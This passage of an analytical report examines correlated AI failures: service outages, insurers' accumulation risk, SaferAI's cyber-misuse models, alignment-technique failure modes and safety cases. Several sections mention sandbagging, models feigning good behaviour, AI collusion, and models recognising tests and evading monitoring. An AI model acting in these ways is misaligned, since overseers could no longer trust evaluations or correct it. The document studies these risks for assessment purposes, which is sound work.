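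Identical copies are a simpler case. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two navigation computers with the same hardware and software. The backup computer shut down when a number grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The same error shut down the active computer within a tenth of a second, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The inquiry board found that the designers had prepared for random hardware faults, for which a second computer is a sensible protection. The second copy gave no protection against this software fault, as the earlier formula predicts when θ is 0 or 1.

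### Outages and faults in deployed AI

Providers' accounts of their failures describe the same mechanisms in AI services. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its video service Sora all failed for more than four hours. According to OpenAI, engineers had installed a new monitoring program across its server clusters, and in the large clusters it overloaded the software that manages them. The fault depended on cluster size, so a trial on a smaller cluster had missed it and many large clusters were hit at once. Stored network addresses kept services running for a while after the damage was done, so the rollout continued before anyone noticed the fault.

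Competing AI services can fail together when they rely on the same supplier. Cloudflare handles web traffic for many sites, and on 18 November 2025 a change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software that read it crashed across Cloudflare's network. Users lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude for much of the next three hours, although nothing was wrong with either model.

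Two AI services that are each unavailable for 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year, would be down together for about 13 minutes a year if their outages were independent. A single shared outage of three hours would raise the total to 3.2 hours, about 15 times as long. That outage would make up only 7 per cent of each service's downtime, so a customer who looked at either record alone would hardly notice the shared cause.

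The financial cost of such events is uncertain even afterwards. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion for a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider. The reinsurer Munich Re cited the outage as evidence that exposure builds up when businesses share a few providers.

Outages are among the best-documented coincident failures in deployed AI, but they are a poor guide to catastrophe. A model that has stopped cannot help a criminal, and for many of the harms that worry assessors, stopping is the safe outcome. Faults that leave the model running are more relevant. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September of that year. One sent requests to the wrong kind of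 server and, in the worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. The errors were concentrated among certain users, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The effect also varied with the host. On Amazon's platform, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent. Two customers using Sonnet 4 could therefore face quite different risks on the same day, and an assessor who treated the shared model as the only common cause would have missed the more important one, request routing.

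### What insurers know about accumulated losses

Whether AI failures coincide matters to insurers because their business depends on losses that mostly do not. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) explains that if customers' losses are independent, the spread of a portfolio's total loss relative to its average falls with the square root of the number of customers, which makes a large portfolio safer than a small one.

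If an insurer covers 10,000 firms that each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI fault, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is $3.2 million. If β is 0.1, so that a shared fault hits all the firms together once in 10,000 years on average, the expected payment is the same but the standard deviation is $100 million. That is ten times the expected payment, and the ratio stays the same however many firms the insurer adds.

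European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For this portfolio, that is $19 million if the firms' losses are independent and $18 million if there is a shared fault. The requirement is a Value at Risk, so it does not reflect the $10 billion loss when the rare shared fault occurs. It falls slightly because fewer losses are independent.

The insurance broker Aon warned in November 2026 that failures at major technology providers could expose insurers to systemic losses (Visavadia, 2026). The news aggregator AllMind AI summarises industry warnings, including a figure from Aon, that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one failure of an AI agent. Both warnings concern what insurers could bear, and neither includes a probability.

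The most detailed recent study is *The AI resilience challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026. According to the announcement in the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), its main finding is that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes the two mechanisms. The first is concentration, where many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. The second is correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision logic, even if they have no supplier in common.

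Concentration is like the cable failures at Browns Ferry, and correlation is like the errors shared by the 27 programs. The two require different precautions. A company can find a common supplier by tracing its contracts, but it has to test two unconnected systems on the same inputs to learn whether they make the same mistakes. Correlated errors may also take time to notice. Zurich expects them to appear as patterns in complaints, claims and lawsuits across organisations with no obvious connection.

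The study draws on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The study is useful as a list of causes to look for, but an assessor can't derive a correlation from it. Because most of the interviewees were Zurich executives, it mostly records how one insurer sees the problem.

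The study sorts risks into four zones, from limited losses that existing policies can in principle cover to systemic ones whose scale and causes are very hard to determine in advance. Its example of shared dependence is the global IT outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike found that a bug in its checking software had let the update through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often needed repair by hand. The checks had missed a fault that was then copied to many machines, as might happen with a new AI model.

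### Exclusions are weak evidence

Many insurers have responded by trying to exclude AI from their policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and finds that American state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. W. R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes an optional generative AI exclusion from the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July more insurers were asking regulators for permission to use the Office's three AI exclusions.

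Not all insurers are retreating. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI. Some specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, though Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

These exclusions are better explained by insurers' inability to estimate the likelihood of joint AI failures than by a judgement that such failures are likely. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability. Allen reports that generative AI failed three. It failed on maximum possible loss, because a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once, and on information asymmetry, because an insurer cannot check how a customer uses AI.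 Allen also cites a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association in which most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data".

Ordinary lawsuits give insurers another reason to withdraw. American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, and an insurer might want to avoid those even if it did not believe in systemic failure. Allen illustrates the range of losses with a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. None of these cases involved one fault harming many customers at the same time, so they provide no evidence about dependence.

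The AI insurance claims that do exist are hard to find. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's warning that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure, because other losses fall under cyber, directors' liability and general liability policies. Spreading losses across policies in this way obscures the dependence between them as well as their cost. If one flawed model causes ten losses and insurers file them under three kinds of policy, the records will look like ten unrelated events.

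Better records would help insurers estimate β for small losses. If they recorded 100 AI failures and traced ten to causes that affected every customer of a system, they would estimate β at 0.1, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.05 to 0.18. If they recorded 20 failures and none had a shared cause, β could still be as high as 0.14. For AI catastrophes there are no failures to classify, so β could be anywhere from 0 to 1. An assessor can use the value from minor incidents only by assuming that common causes are no more frequent among the worst failures than among mild ones, which would have been badly wrong for the diesel generators at Fukushima.

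## How current AI risk models treat dependence

AI risk modellers have no records of joint catastrophes, so they have to decide how much dependence to assume. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Their organisation, the non-profit SaferAI, published some of the most detailed of these attempts in December 2025 and explained in the papers what its models leave out and why.

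### Nine models of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split an attack into steps that must all succeed. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.

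The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part, and they assessed only one of the nine risk models, which concerns ransomware attacks on small businesses. For that risk model alone, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, in two rounds. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts.

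A Bayesian network joins the factors. Murray and colleagues, who describe the method, preferred it to plain fault trees and event trees because it can represent shared causes. The probability that an attacker completes a path of k steps is the product

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

and if there are K alternative paths, the probability that at least one works is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K)

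The first formula is exact if each p is the probability of a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. The second assumes that the paths succeed or fail independently.

Murray and colleagues mention two ways to add dependence. Modellers can represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a node with an arrow to every step it affects. If they can't identify a shared cause, they can join the factors with a copula. The researchers left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity. The main shared causes in those models are the benchmark scores, and each scenario assumes one broad class of attacker.

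Their reasons are mostly practical. Conditioning every factor on every other would take too much computation and require far too many questions to experts, who already spent up to a month working part-time on a single model. More parameters would also risk overfitting, and the researchers wanted a first version that others could follow and criticise. They say several of the refinements they omitted are compatible with the method, so later versions could add them.

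The simulation does introduce some dependence, because each trial draws all the factors from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks a year at $1 million each, and another expects 100 at $10 million each. Sampling one expert at a time gives a loss of $1 billion in half the trials and an average of $505 million. If the simulation drew the two factors from separately chosen experts, only a quarter of trials would reach $1 billion and the average would be $303 million.

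This captures disagreement between experts but not errors that one expert repeats across factors. An expert who underestimates how much AI helps with one step has probably underestimated it for the others, but the simulation draws that expert's factors separately once the benchmark scores are fixed. If each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of three, their product is uncertain by a factor of nine when the errors are independent and 81 when they all go the same way. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did on the one model that both assessed, so sampling by expert probably adds less dependence to the other eight models.

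### Whether the previous step is enough

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* conditions the probability of each attack step only on the step before it, instead of on all earlier steps. It argues that this simplification should not change the overall probability, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. An attack does fail in that case, but this does not imply that the overall probability stays the same.

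Suppose an attacker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 and an unskilled one with probability 0.1. For a given skill level, the steps are independent. The table shows the probability of completing ten steps.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ | 17% |
| Each step conditional on the previous one | 0.5 × 0.82⁹ | 8% |
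| All steps independent | 0.5¹⁰ | 0.1% |

Suppose a skilled attacker succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 and an unskilled one with probability 0.1. An attacker of unknown skill succeeds at the first step half the time. Those who succeed are skilled with probability 0.9, so they succeed at the second step with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Those who succeed twice are almost certainly skilled, and their chance at the third step is 0.89. The shortened chain keeps using 0.82 because it bases each step's probability only on the result of the step before. The gap is small at each step, but over ten steps it halves the estimated probability that the attack succeeds.

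The shortened chain gives half the exact result, while the independent product is about 180 times too low. This advantage shrinks when attackers differ less. With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the exact result is 0.31 per cent, the shortened chain gives 0.14 per cent and independence gives 0.10 per cent. The shortened chain is then barely better than assuming independence, because one success is weak evidence of an attacker's skill, much weaker than nine successes.

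The error would not arise if the experts took "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the attack had completed every step so far. If an attack's steps have a fixed order, nobody can reach the fifth without completing the first four, so conditioning on the fifth also conditions on the first four. Murray and colleagues quote a formula of this kind from Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. Nobody can misuse a capability that does not exist, so the last term needs no further condition.

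Murray and colleagues also describe their estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural, and some experts may have read the question that way. But the steps in the cyber models need not follow the order of execution, and one step can cover several uses of the same tactic. An expert might therefore picture everyone who can complete the previous step, including many who would have failed an earlier one.

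The error would also disappear if the scenario and the benchmark scores fixed everything that the steps have in common. The researchers partly rely on this, noting that conditioning on benchmarks helps to capture dependence across steps. But benchmark scores describe the AI model and leave out differences between criminal groups in the same class and between their victims. A badly defended company, for example, is easier to attack at every step. The simplest remedy is to ask experts, "If the attack has succeeded at every step so far, how likely is it to succeed at this one?" This adds no questions, although experts may find the condition harder to imagine.

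The same hidden skill makes the independence formula overestimate the chance of success when an attacker has alternative routes. Suppose that an attacker can get in by phishing or through a software flaw, and that each route has the success probabilities of the first example. Independence gives a 75 per cent chance that at least one works. The true figure is 59 per cent, because an unskilled attacker who fails at one will probably fail at the other. A model that contains both long chains and alternative routes can therefore underestimate the risk from the chains and overestimate the risk from the alternatives.

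### Which way the independence assumption errs

The direction of the error depends on which combination of events causes the harm. Suppose ten companies each face one attack that would cost $1 million. In half of all years, the software they share has a serious flaw and each attack succeeds with probability 0.9. In other years, the probability is 0.1. The next table compares this with ten independent attacks that each succeed half the time.

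| Outcome | Independent attacks | Common software |
|---|---|---|
| All ten succeed | 0.1% | 17% |
| At least nine succeed | 1% | 37% |
| At least one succeeds | 99.9% | 83% |
| Expected total loss | $5 million | $5 million |

Positive dependence between failures raises both the probability that all of them occur and the probability that none do. An assessor who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the probability that every safeguard fails or that an attack completes every step, and will overestimate the probability of at least one failure. The expected total loss will still be correct, but the estimated distribution of total loss will have too thin a tail.

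*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) states a theorem about dependence between failures in AI agents that work in several steps. Positive dependence makes overall failure less likely if a single wrong step spoils the task, and more likely if a redundant system fails only when all its components fail. In the paper's example, dependence that tightens the bound on the first kind of failure by 15 per cent would raise the joint probability of two failures "by the same factor". For two failures, however, the changes match in absolute size, because the probability of at least one failure and the probability of both always add up to the sum of the two individual failure probabilities.

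Dependence between two safeguards lowers the probability that at least one fails by the same amount as it raises the probability that both fail, but when failures are rare, the proportional changes are very different. For the two safeguards from the earlier table, which each fail 1 per cent of the time, replacing independence with a t copula cuts the probability that at least one fails by about a seventh and raises the probability that both fail 29-fold. Dependence between rare failures is therefore of little benefit where any single failure is a concern, but it is a serious danger to someone relying on a backup.

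The reassuring result about expected losses applies only to sums. SaferAI's models multiply their factors, and the average of a product depends on how the factors vary together:

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Murray and colleagues point out that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, a dependence that their models omit. Suppose there are either 10 attackers with a 2 per cent success rate or 50 with a 10 per cent success rate, with equal probability. If each attacks once, the expected number of successes is 2.6. Assuming independence means multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate, which gives 1.8 and so understates even the expected loss.

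Adding up harms that were assessed separately can also give the wrong total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, accepts that dependence does not change the expected sum of losses, but warns that isolated assessments may miss overlapping consequences and failures of safeguards that several domains rely on. Two disasters that would kill the same people do less harm together than the sum of their separate harms, whereas an epidemic and a cyber attack that closes hospitals during it do more.

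Murray and colleagues assume in their calculations that the evaluations are accurate. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), every estimate based on the scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this to be "a massive common cause of underestimation" that would dominate any other parameter, but their calculations do not include it.

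SaferAI's networks could represent dependence by treating the benchmark score they already include as a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. A single draw of a higher true capability would then raise several factors together. The published results fix the score at either the level of the best AI systems in October 2025 or that of a system able to solve every task. Using a distribution would not require a copula, but it would require estimates of how often tests understate capability, and by how much. The two benchmarks would also need to be linked, since the same hidden ability could affect both. Because SaferAI does not combine its nine scenarios into a total, its results include no overall estimate for the case where all nine are worse than expected at once.

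### A copula pipeline and a table of shared weaknesses

Perrier does use a Gaussian copula, to link demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery at an imaginary logistics company. Replacing people with AI at a stage usually improves its average performance but adds a small chance of a bad failure. For instance, AI cuts the average picking time from 10 units to 8, but in 2 per cent of cases the time is drawn from a Pareto distribution, which allows extreme delays.

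With AI at all three stages, the 95 per cent Value at Risk falls from 42.8 to 30.6, while the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes rises from 50.5 to 63.1. A company that looked only at the first measure would conclude that AI had reduced its risk. Perrier also ran a version in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with probabilities that depend on its current state. In that version, full automation raises both measures.

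These runs show little about the effect of dependence. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, and the extreme outcomes come mainly from the heavy-tailed distributions that Perrier assumed for AI failures. In the published comparisons, Perrier varies the amount of AI but never sets the correlations to zero to show what they contribute. The total adds a percentage forecasting error to two durations, so it has no clear unit. Perrier presents the figures as hypothetical, and they are best read as a demonstration of the procedure.

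Dung and Mai take a different approach and ask which alignment techniques, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as intended, would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques against seven such conditions, which they call failure modes:

- developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to feign good behaviour
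- AI systems collude
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations

Three of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examine train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from a weaker model. These three take few resources and fit current practice, but Dung and Mai conclude that they share almost all their failure modes, so combining them adds less protection than combining three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, so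 it is not vulnerable to collusion, but a model that became deceptive early might evade it. Six of the seven techniques, including these two, remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failure modes differ from those of existing techniques over a more reliable one that shares them. Suppose an existing technique fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10 per cent of the time, but always together with the first, leaves a 10 per cent risk that both fail, whereas adding one that fails 20 per cent of the time, but independently, reduces that risk to 2 per cent.

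Their comparison is a theoretical analysis that they call highly exploratory. Each entry records only whether a condition gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, and the comparison gives no correlations. To turn it into a risk model, an assessor would need the probability of each condition and the probability that each technique fails under it. Suppose that dangerous generalisation has a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and that three techniques each fail half the time when it occurs and 5 per cent of the time when it does not. If nothing else links their failures, all three fail with probability 1.3 per cent, about 15 times the product of their marginal probabilities.

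### Safety cases and company risk reports

AI companies tend to argue that a system is safe instead of calculating a total risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to build safety cases into their safety frameworks, and some researchers have tried to assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining these probabilities often assume, questionably, that the arguments are independent.

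The danger of assuming independence depends on how a safety case combines its claims. If a case needs ten claims to be true and each is 95 per cent certain, independence gives 60 per cent confidence in the conclusion. The figure would be 95 per cent under perfect positive dependence, so assuming independence is cautious here. But many safety arguments also contain backups. A developer might argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, would not try to, and would be stopped if it tried. If any one of these claims is enough to prevent a catastrophe, assuming independence understates the risk when the claims tend to fail together.

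Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains both structures. Its argument about misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The third is that pervasive, unknown and severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Four grounds support this third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of the actual training, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Anthropic concludes from each ground that such misalignment is "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

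Several grounds for "unlikely" support a combined judgement of "very unlikely" only to the extent that they would not all mislead in the same circumstances. Anthropic lists two such circumstances among the report's limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and they may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model with strong covert capabilities could behave well in the assessment and then avoid the monitoring meant to catch what the assessment missed. The first claim would then be false, and the evidence for several others would be weaker.

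In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk was low, on behalf of the independent evaluator METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

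On this reading, the argument has one strong layer and several weak ones, and greater capability would weaken all of them together. A more capable model could do more harm and be better at hiding its aims from tests and monitors. The review does not quantify this dependence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the published text has no redactions. The review is good evidence that an expert reader can accept a conclusion of low risk without accepting that several independent safeguards support it.

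Regulators can ask for a safety margin when developers cannot model the dependence between failure modes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for one. Ziosi and colleagues report that the margin should allow for errors in assessment, including evaluations that fail to reveal a model's abilities, and for people circumventing safeguards. A developer that sets a separate margin for each may still be unprepared if both problems occur together.

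### Models published in 2026

Some newer models still assume independence. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a way to calculate the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. It treats the terms in the numerator of its formula as independent and leaves correlation between them as "a natural extension".

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* goes further because the dependence it models can be measured. It found that an agent's errors at different steps were positively correlated and used this to tighten its bound on the probability that a run contains any error. Developers can estimate this kind of dependence without expert judgement by running an agent on many tasks and counting which steps fail together. The same method would work for safeguards that fail often enough in testing, but it offers no direct estimate for catastrophes.

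Insurance researchers have examined the sources of dependence more closely. Besides reliance on a single provider, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists external triggers that hit separate systems at once and harmful interactions between agents, such as those of two banks. It also describes two causes that are not faults. A provider may withdraw a widely used model, which changes the risks of many businesses at once, and a new model may raise everyone's exposure simply by being more capable, as the paper says of Anthropic's Mythos. The paper notes that providers maintain several families of models with different failure modes, which reduces dependence within one provider, but the benchmark studies of shared errors suggest caution about how much protection this gives.

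Gomes proposes using copulas to model correlated losses among customers of AI software, and lists the Gaussian, t and Archimedean families as ways to add tail dependence. The Gaussian copula, however, adds none. There are no loss records from which to estimate a tail-dependence parameter, so Gomes sees no option but to borrow estimates from cloud outages, software supply-chain failures and faulty model updates. An insurer could do that today for service interruptions, but such events are a poor guide to misuse that follows a missed evaluation.

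## A worked risk model under different dependence assumptions

The examples below work through the missed-capability case and the many-copies case. All the AI figures are invented, so only the comparison between methods applies to a real assessment.

### A dangerous model that testing missed

Suppose a new model has a dangerous capability, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities, perhaps because they used weak prompts or the model held back. Weak testing makes the evaluation more likely to miss the danger. It also makes the misuse safeguard more likely to let a harmful request through, because the developer built the safeguard around the harmful answers the testers managed to produce.

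| Event | Weak testing (20% of cases) | Good testing (80% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation misses the danger | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Safeguard fails | 40% | 5% | 12% |
| Both happen | 24% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by how common weak and good testing are. If weak testing is the only link between the failures, the joint probability is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.052

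An assessor who had only the marginal probabilities and multiplied them would get 2.4 per cent, less than half the true figure of 5.2 per cent. Weak testing accounts for 4.8 of those 5.2 percentage points, although it occurs in only a fifth of cases.

With marginal probabilities of 20 and 12 per cent, the Fréchet bounds allow any joint probability from 0 to 12 per cent. Identifying a common cause reduces this range to a single number only if nothing else links the failures. Without that assumption, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent under weak testing and from 0 to 5 per cent under good testing, so the weighted average still runs from 0 to 12 per cent. An assessor who has found one common cause therefore still has to argue that there is no other link. An obvious candidate is a cascade, in which the missed danger leaves stronger protections switched off.

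The figure of 5.2 per cent applies only if the model is dangerous, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10 per cent, the evaluation raises no false alarms, and the developer holds back every flagged model. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous. The evaluation catches 80 of them, so the developer releases 920 models, including 20 dangerous ones. The safeguard fails on 26 per cent of those 20, or 5.2 on average. The probability that a released model is dangerous and has a failing safeguard is therefore 5.2/920, or 0.57 per cent.

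The safeguard's failure rate is 26 per cent on the dangerous models that are released, compared with 12 per cent across all 100 dangerous models, because those with weak testing are more likely to be released. Weakly tested models make up 12 of the 20 missed models but only 20 of the original 100. The developer would not discover the higher failure rate by trying the safeguard on the 80 dangerous models it caught. Only 8 of those had weak testing, and the safeguard's failure rate on the 80 is 8.5 per cent, about a third of the rate on the released models.

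So far, the safeguard's failure rate describes a single attempt at misuse. Suppose instead that an attacker looks for models with abilities the developer never reported, and makes ten attempts on any weakly tested model and one on any other. If each of the ten attempts independently has a 40 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time. For a dangerous model, the probability that testing misses the danger and an attack succeeds rises from 5.2 to 12.3 per cent.

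That is above the supposed maximum of 12 per cent, which is valid for marginal probabilities of 20 and 12 per cent. The attacker has raised the second to 24 per cent. A worst case that varies only the dependence does not cover an attacker who also changes the marginal probabilities.

### A thousand deployments

Suppose 1,000 deployments of one model each have a 0.1 per cent probability of a serious failure in a given year. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is one a year, and the probability of 50 or more in the same year is below 1 in 10⁶⁵.

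The next version of the model adds a common shock, such as a faulty update, that has a 0.05 per cent chance of occurring each year and makes every deployment fail. To keep each deployment's total failure probability at 0.1 per cent, the probability of failure from other causes must be about 0.05 per cent. The expected number of failures is still one a year, half of it from shocks, but the probability of 50 or more failures in a year is now 0.05 per cent.

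| Assumption | 5 or more fail | 50 or more fail | 900 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.36% | negligible | negligible |
| Common shock | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| One-factor Gaussian with the same pairwise error correlation | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| All always fail together | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest possible | 20% | 2% | 0.11% |

Adding the shock makes ordinary years look safer, because the chance of a year without any failure rises from 37 to 61 per cent and five or more failures become rarer. A 20-year record has a 99 per cent chance of containing no shock. An analyst who relied on a record without one would estimate a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent per deployment, understating even the marginal probability by half.

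The last row of the table gives an upper limit on the probability, which is the expected number of failures divided by the threshold. For 50 failures, the limit is 1/50, or 2 per cent. The probability reaches this limit if exactly 50 deployments, chosen at random, fail together in 2 per cent of years. Complete dependence gives only 0.1 per cent, so it is far from the worst case at this threshold.

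The share of deployments that the shock hits matters as much as how often it occurs. Suppose it hits each deployment with a probability of 10 per cent, instead of hitting all of them. To still cause half of all failures, it must occur ten times as often, with a probability of 0.5 per cent a year. It would typically hit about 100 deployments, so the probability of 50 or more failures would also be about 0.5 per cent.

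### Worst-case bounds on total losses

The worst arrangement is harder to find when losses vary in size, as they usually do. *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation* (Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf, 2013) gives an algorithm that approximates the highest Value at Risk possible for a given set of marginal distributions.

Suppose that, in the worst 1 per cent of years, two systems each lose $1 million, $2 million or $3 million with equal probability. If their losses rise together, the possible totals are $2 million, $4 million and $6 million, and the 99 per cent Value at Risk is the smallest of these, $2 million. If the largest loss of one system instead coincides with the smallest loss of the other, every total is $4 million and the Value at Risk doubles.

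For more systems, the algorithm arranges the losses in a table with one column per system. It reorders each column in turn so that its largest losses fall in the rows where the other columns have the smallest totals, and repeats this until the smallest row total stops rising. Actuarial Review's *Actuarial Expertise* describes the resulting arrangement as near-optimal.

If each failure among the 1,000 deployments costs $1 million, the 99 per cent Value at Risk is $4 million under independence. It is zero if all the deployments always fail together, because that happens in only 0.1 per cent of years. It reaches its highest possible value, $100 million, if exactly 100 deployments fail in 1 per cent of years.

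Aas and Puccetti (2014), in *Bounds on total economic capital*, applied the algorithm to DNB, the largest Norwegian bank. DNB estimated its losses from six kinds of risk separately and combined them with a t copula. It had no data on the six together, so it relied entirely on expert opinion to choose the copula. The bank wanted an AA credit rating, which corresponds to a default probability of about 0.03 per cent a year, so it calculated the capital needed to cover losses up to the 99.97th percentile.

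| Assumption | Capital needed (billion kroner) |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 62.2 |
| Independence | 66.2 |
| DNB's t copula | 77.9 |
| Perfect positive dependence | 93.8 |
| Highest possible | 105.9 |

Under perfect positive dependence, the total capital needed is the sum of the capital needed for each risk alone. The highest possible figure is 13 per cent above this sum, although many people regard the sum as highly conservative. The highest possible figure is still only 1.7 times the lowest, mainly because credit losses alone require 61.9 billion kroner. In both AI examples, by contrast, the lowest possible probability of the joint disaster is zero, so the range is less informative.

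Aas and Puccetti also point out that the highest value depends only on the tails of the marginal distributions. There is always a worst-case copula with an overall correlation of zero, so showing that the risks are uncorrelated does not lower the bound. The bank's own simulations had few points in the tail, with only 750 of 2.5 million beyond the 99.97th percentile.

*Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018) describes bounds from marginal distributions alone as "impractically far apart" in real applications. It lists extra information that can narrow them, such as a limit on the variance of the total, a partly specified factor model, or a limit on the distance between the true copula and a reference copula. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) develops bounds for cases where the dependence is only partly known.

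An assessor can also trust a fitted model in one region and assume nothing about dependence elsewhere, an approach by Bernard and Vanduffel that *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) describes. For the 1,000 deployments, this could mean assuming independence in 99.9 per cent of years and nothing about dependence in the rest. The highest possible probability of 50 or more failures then falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This new limit equals the share of years in which the assessor does not trust the model, so the assessor has to justify that share.

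Extra information can also make a bound wrong. After 20 years without a shock, an analyst would estimate both the mean and the variance of the annual number of failures at about 0.5. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, would then put the probability of 50 or more failures at no more than 0.5/(0.5 + 49.5²), or 0.02 per cent. The true probability in the shock model is 0.05 per cent. The inequality is valid, but the bound is too low because the analyst estimated the variance from years without a shock.

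### Choosing a representation

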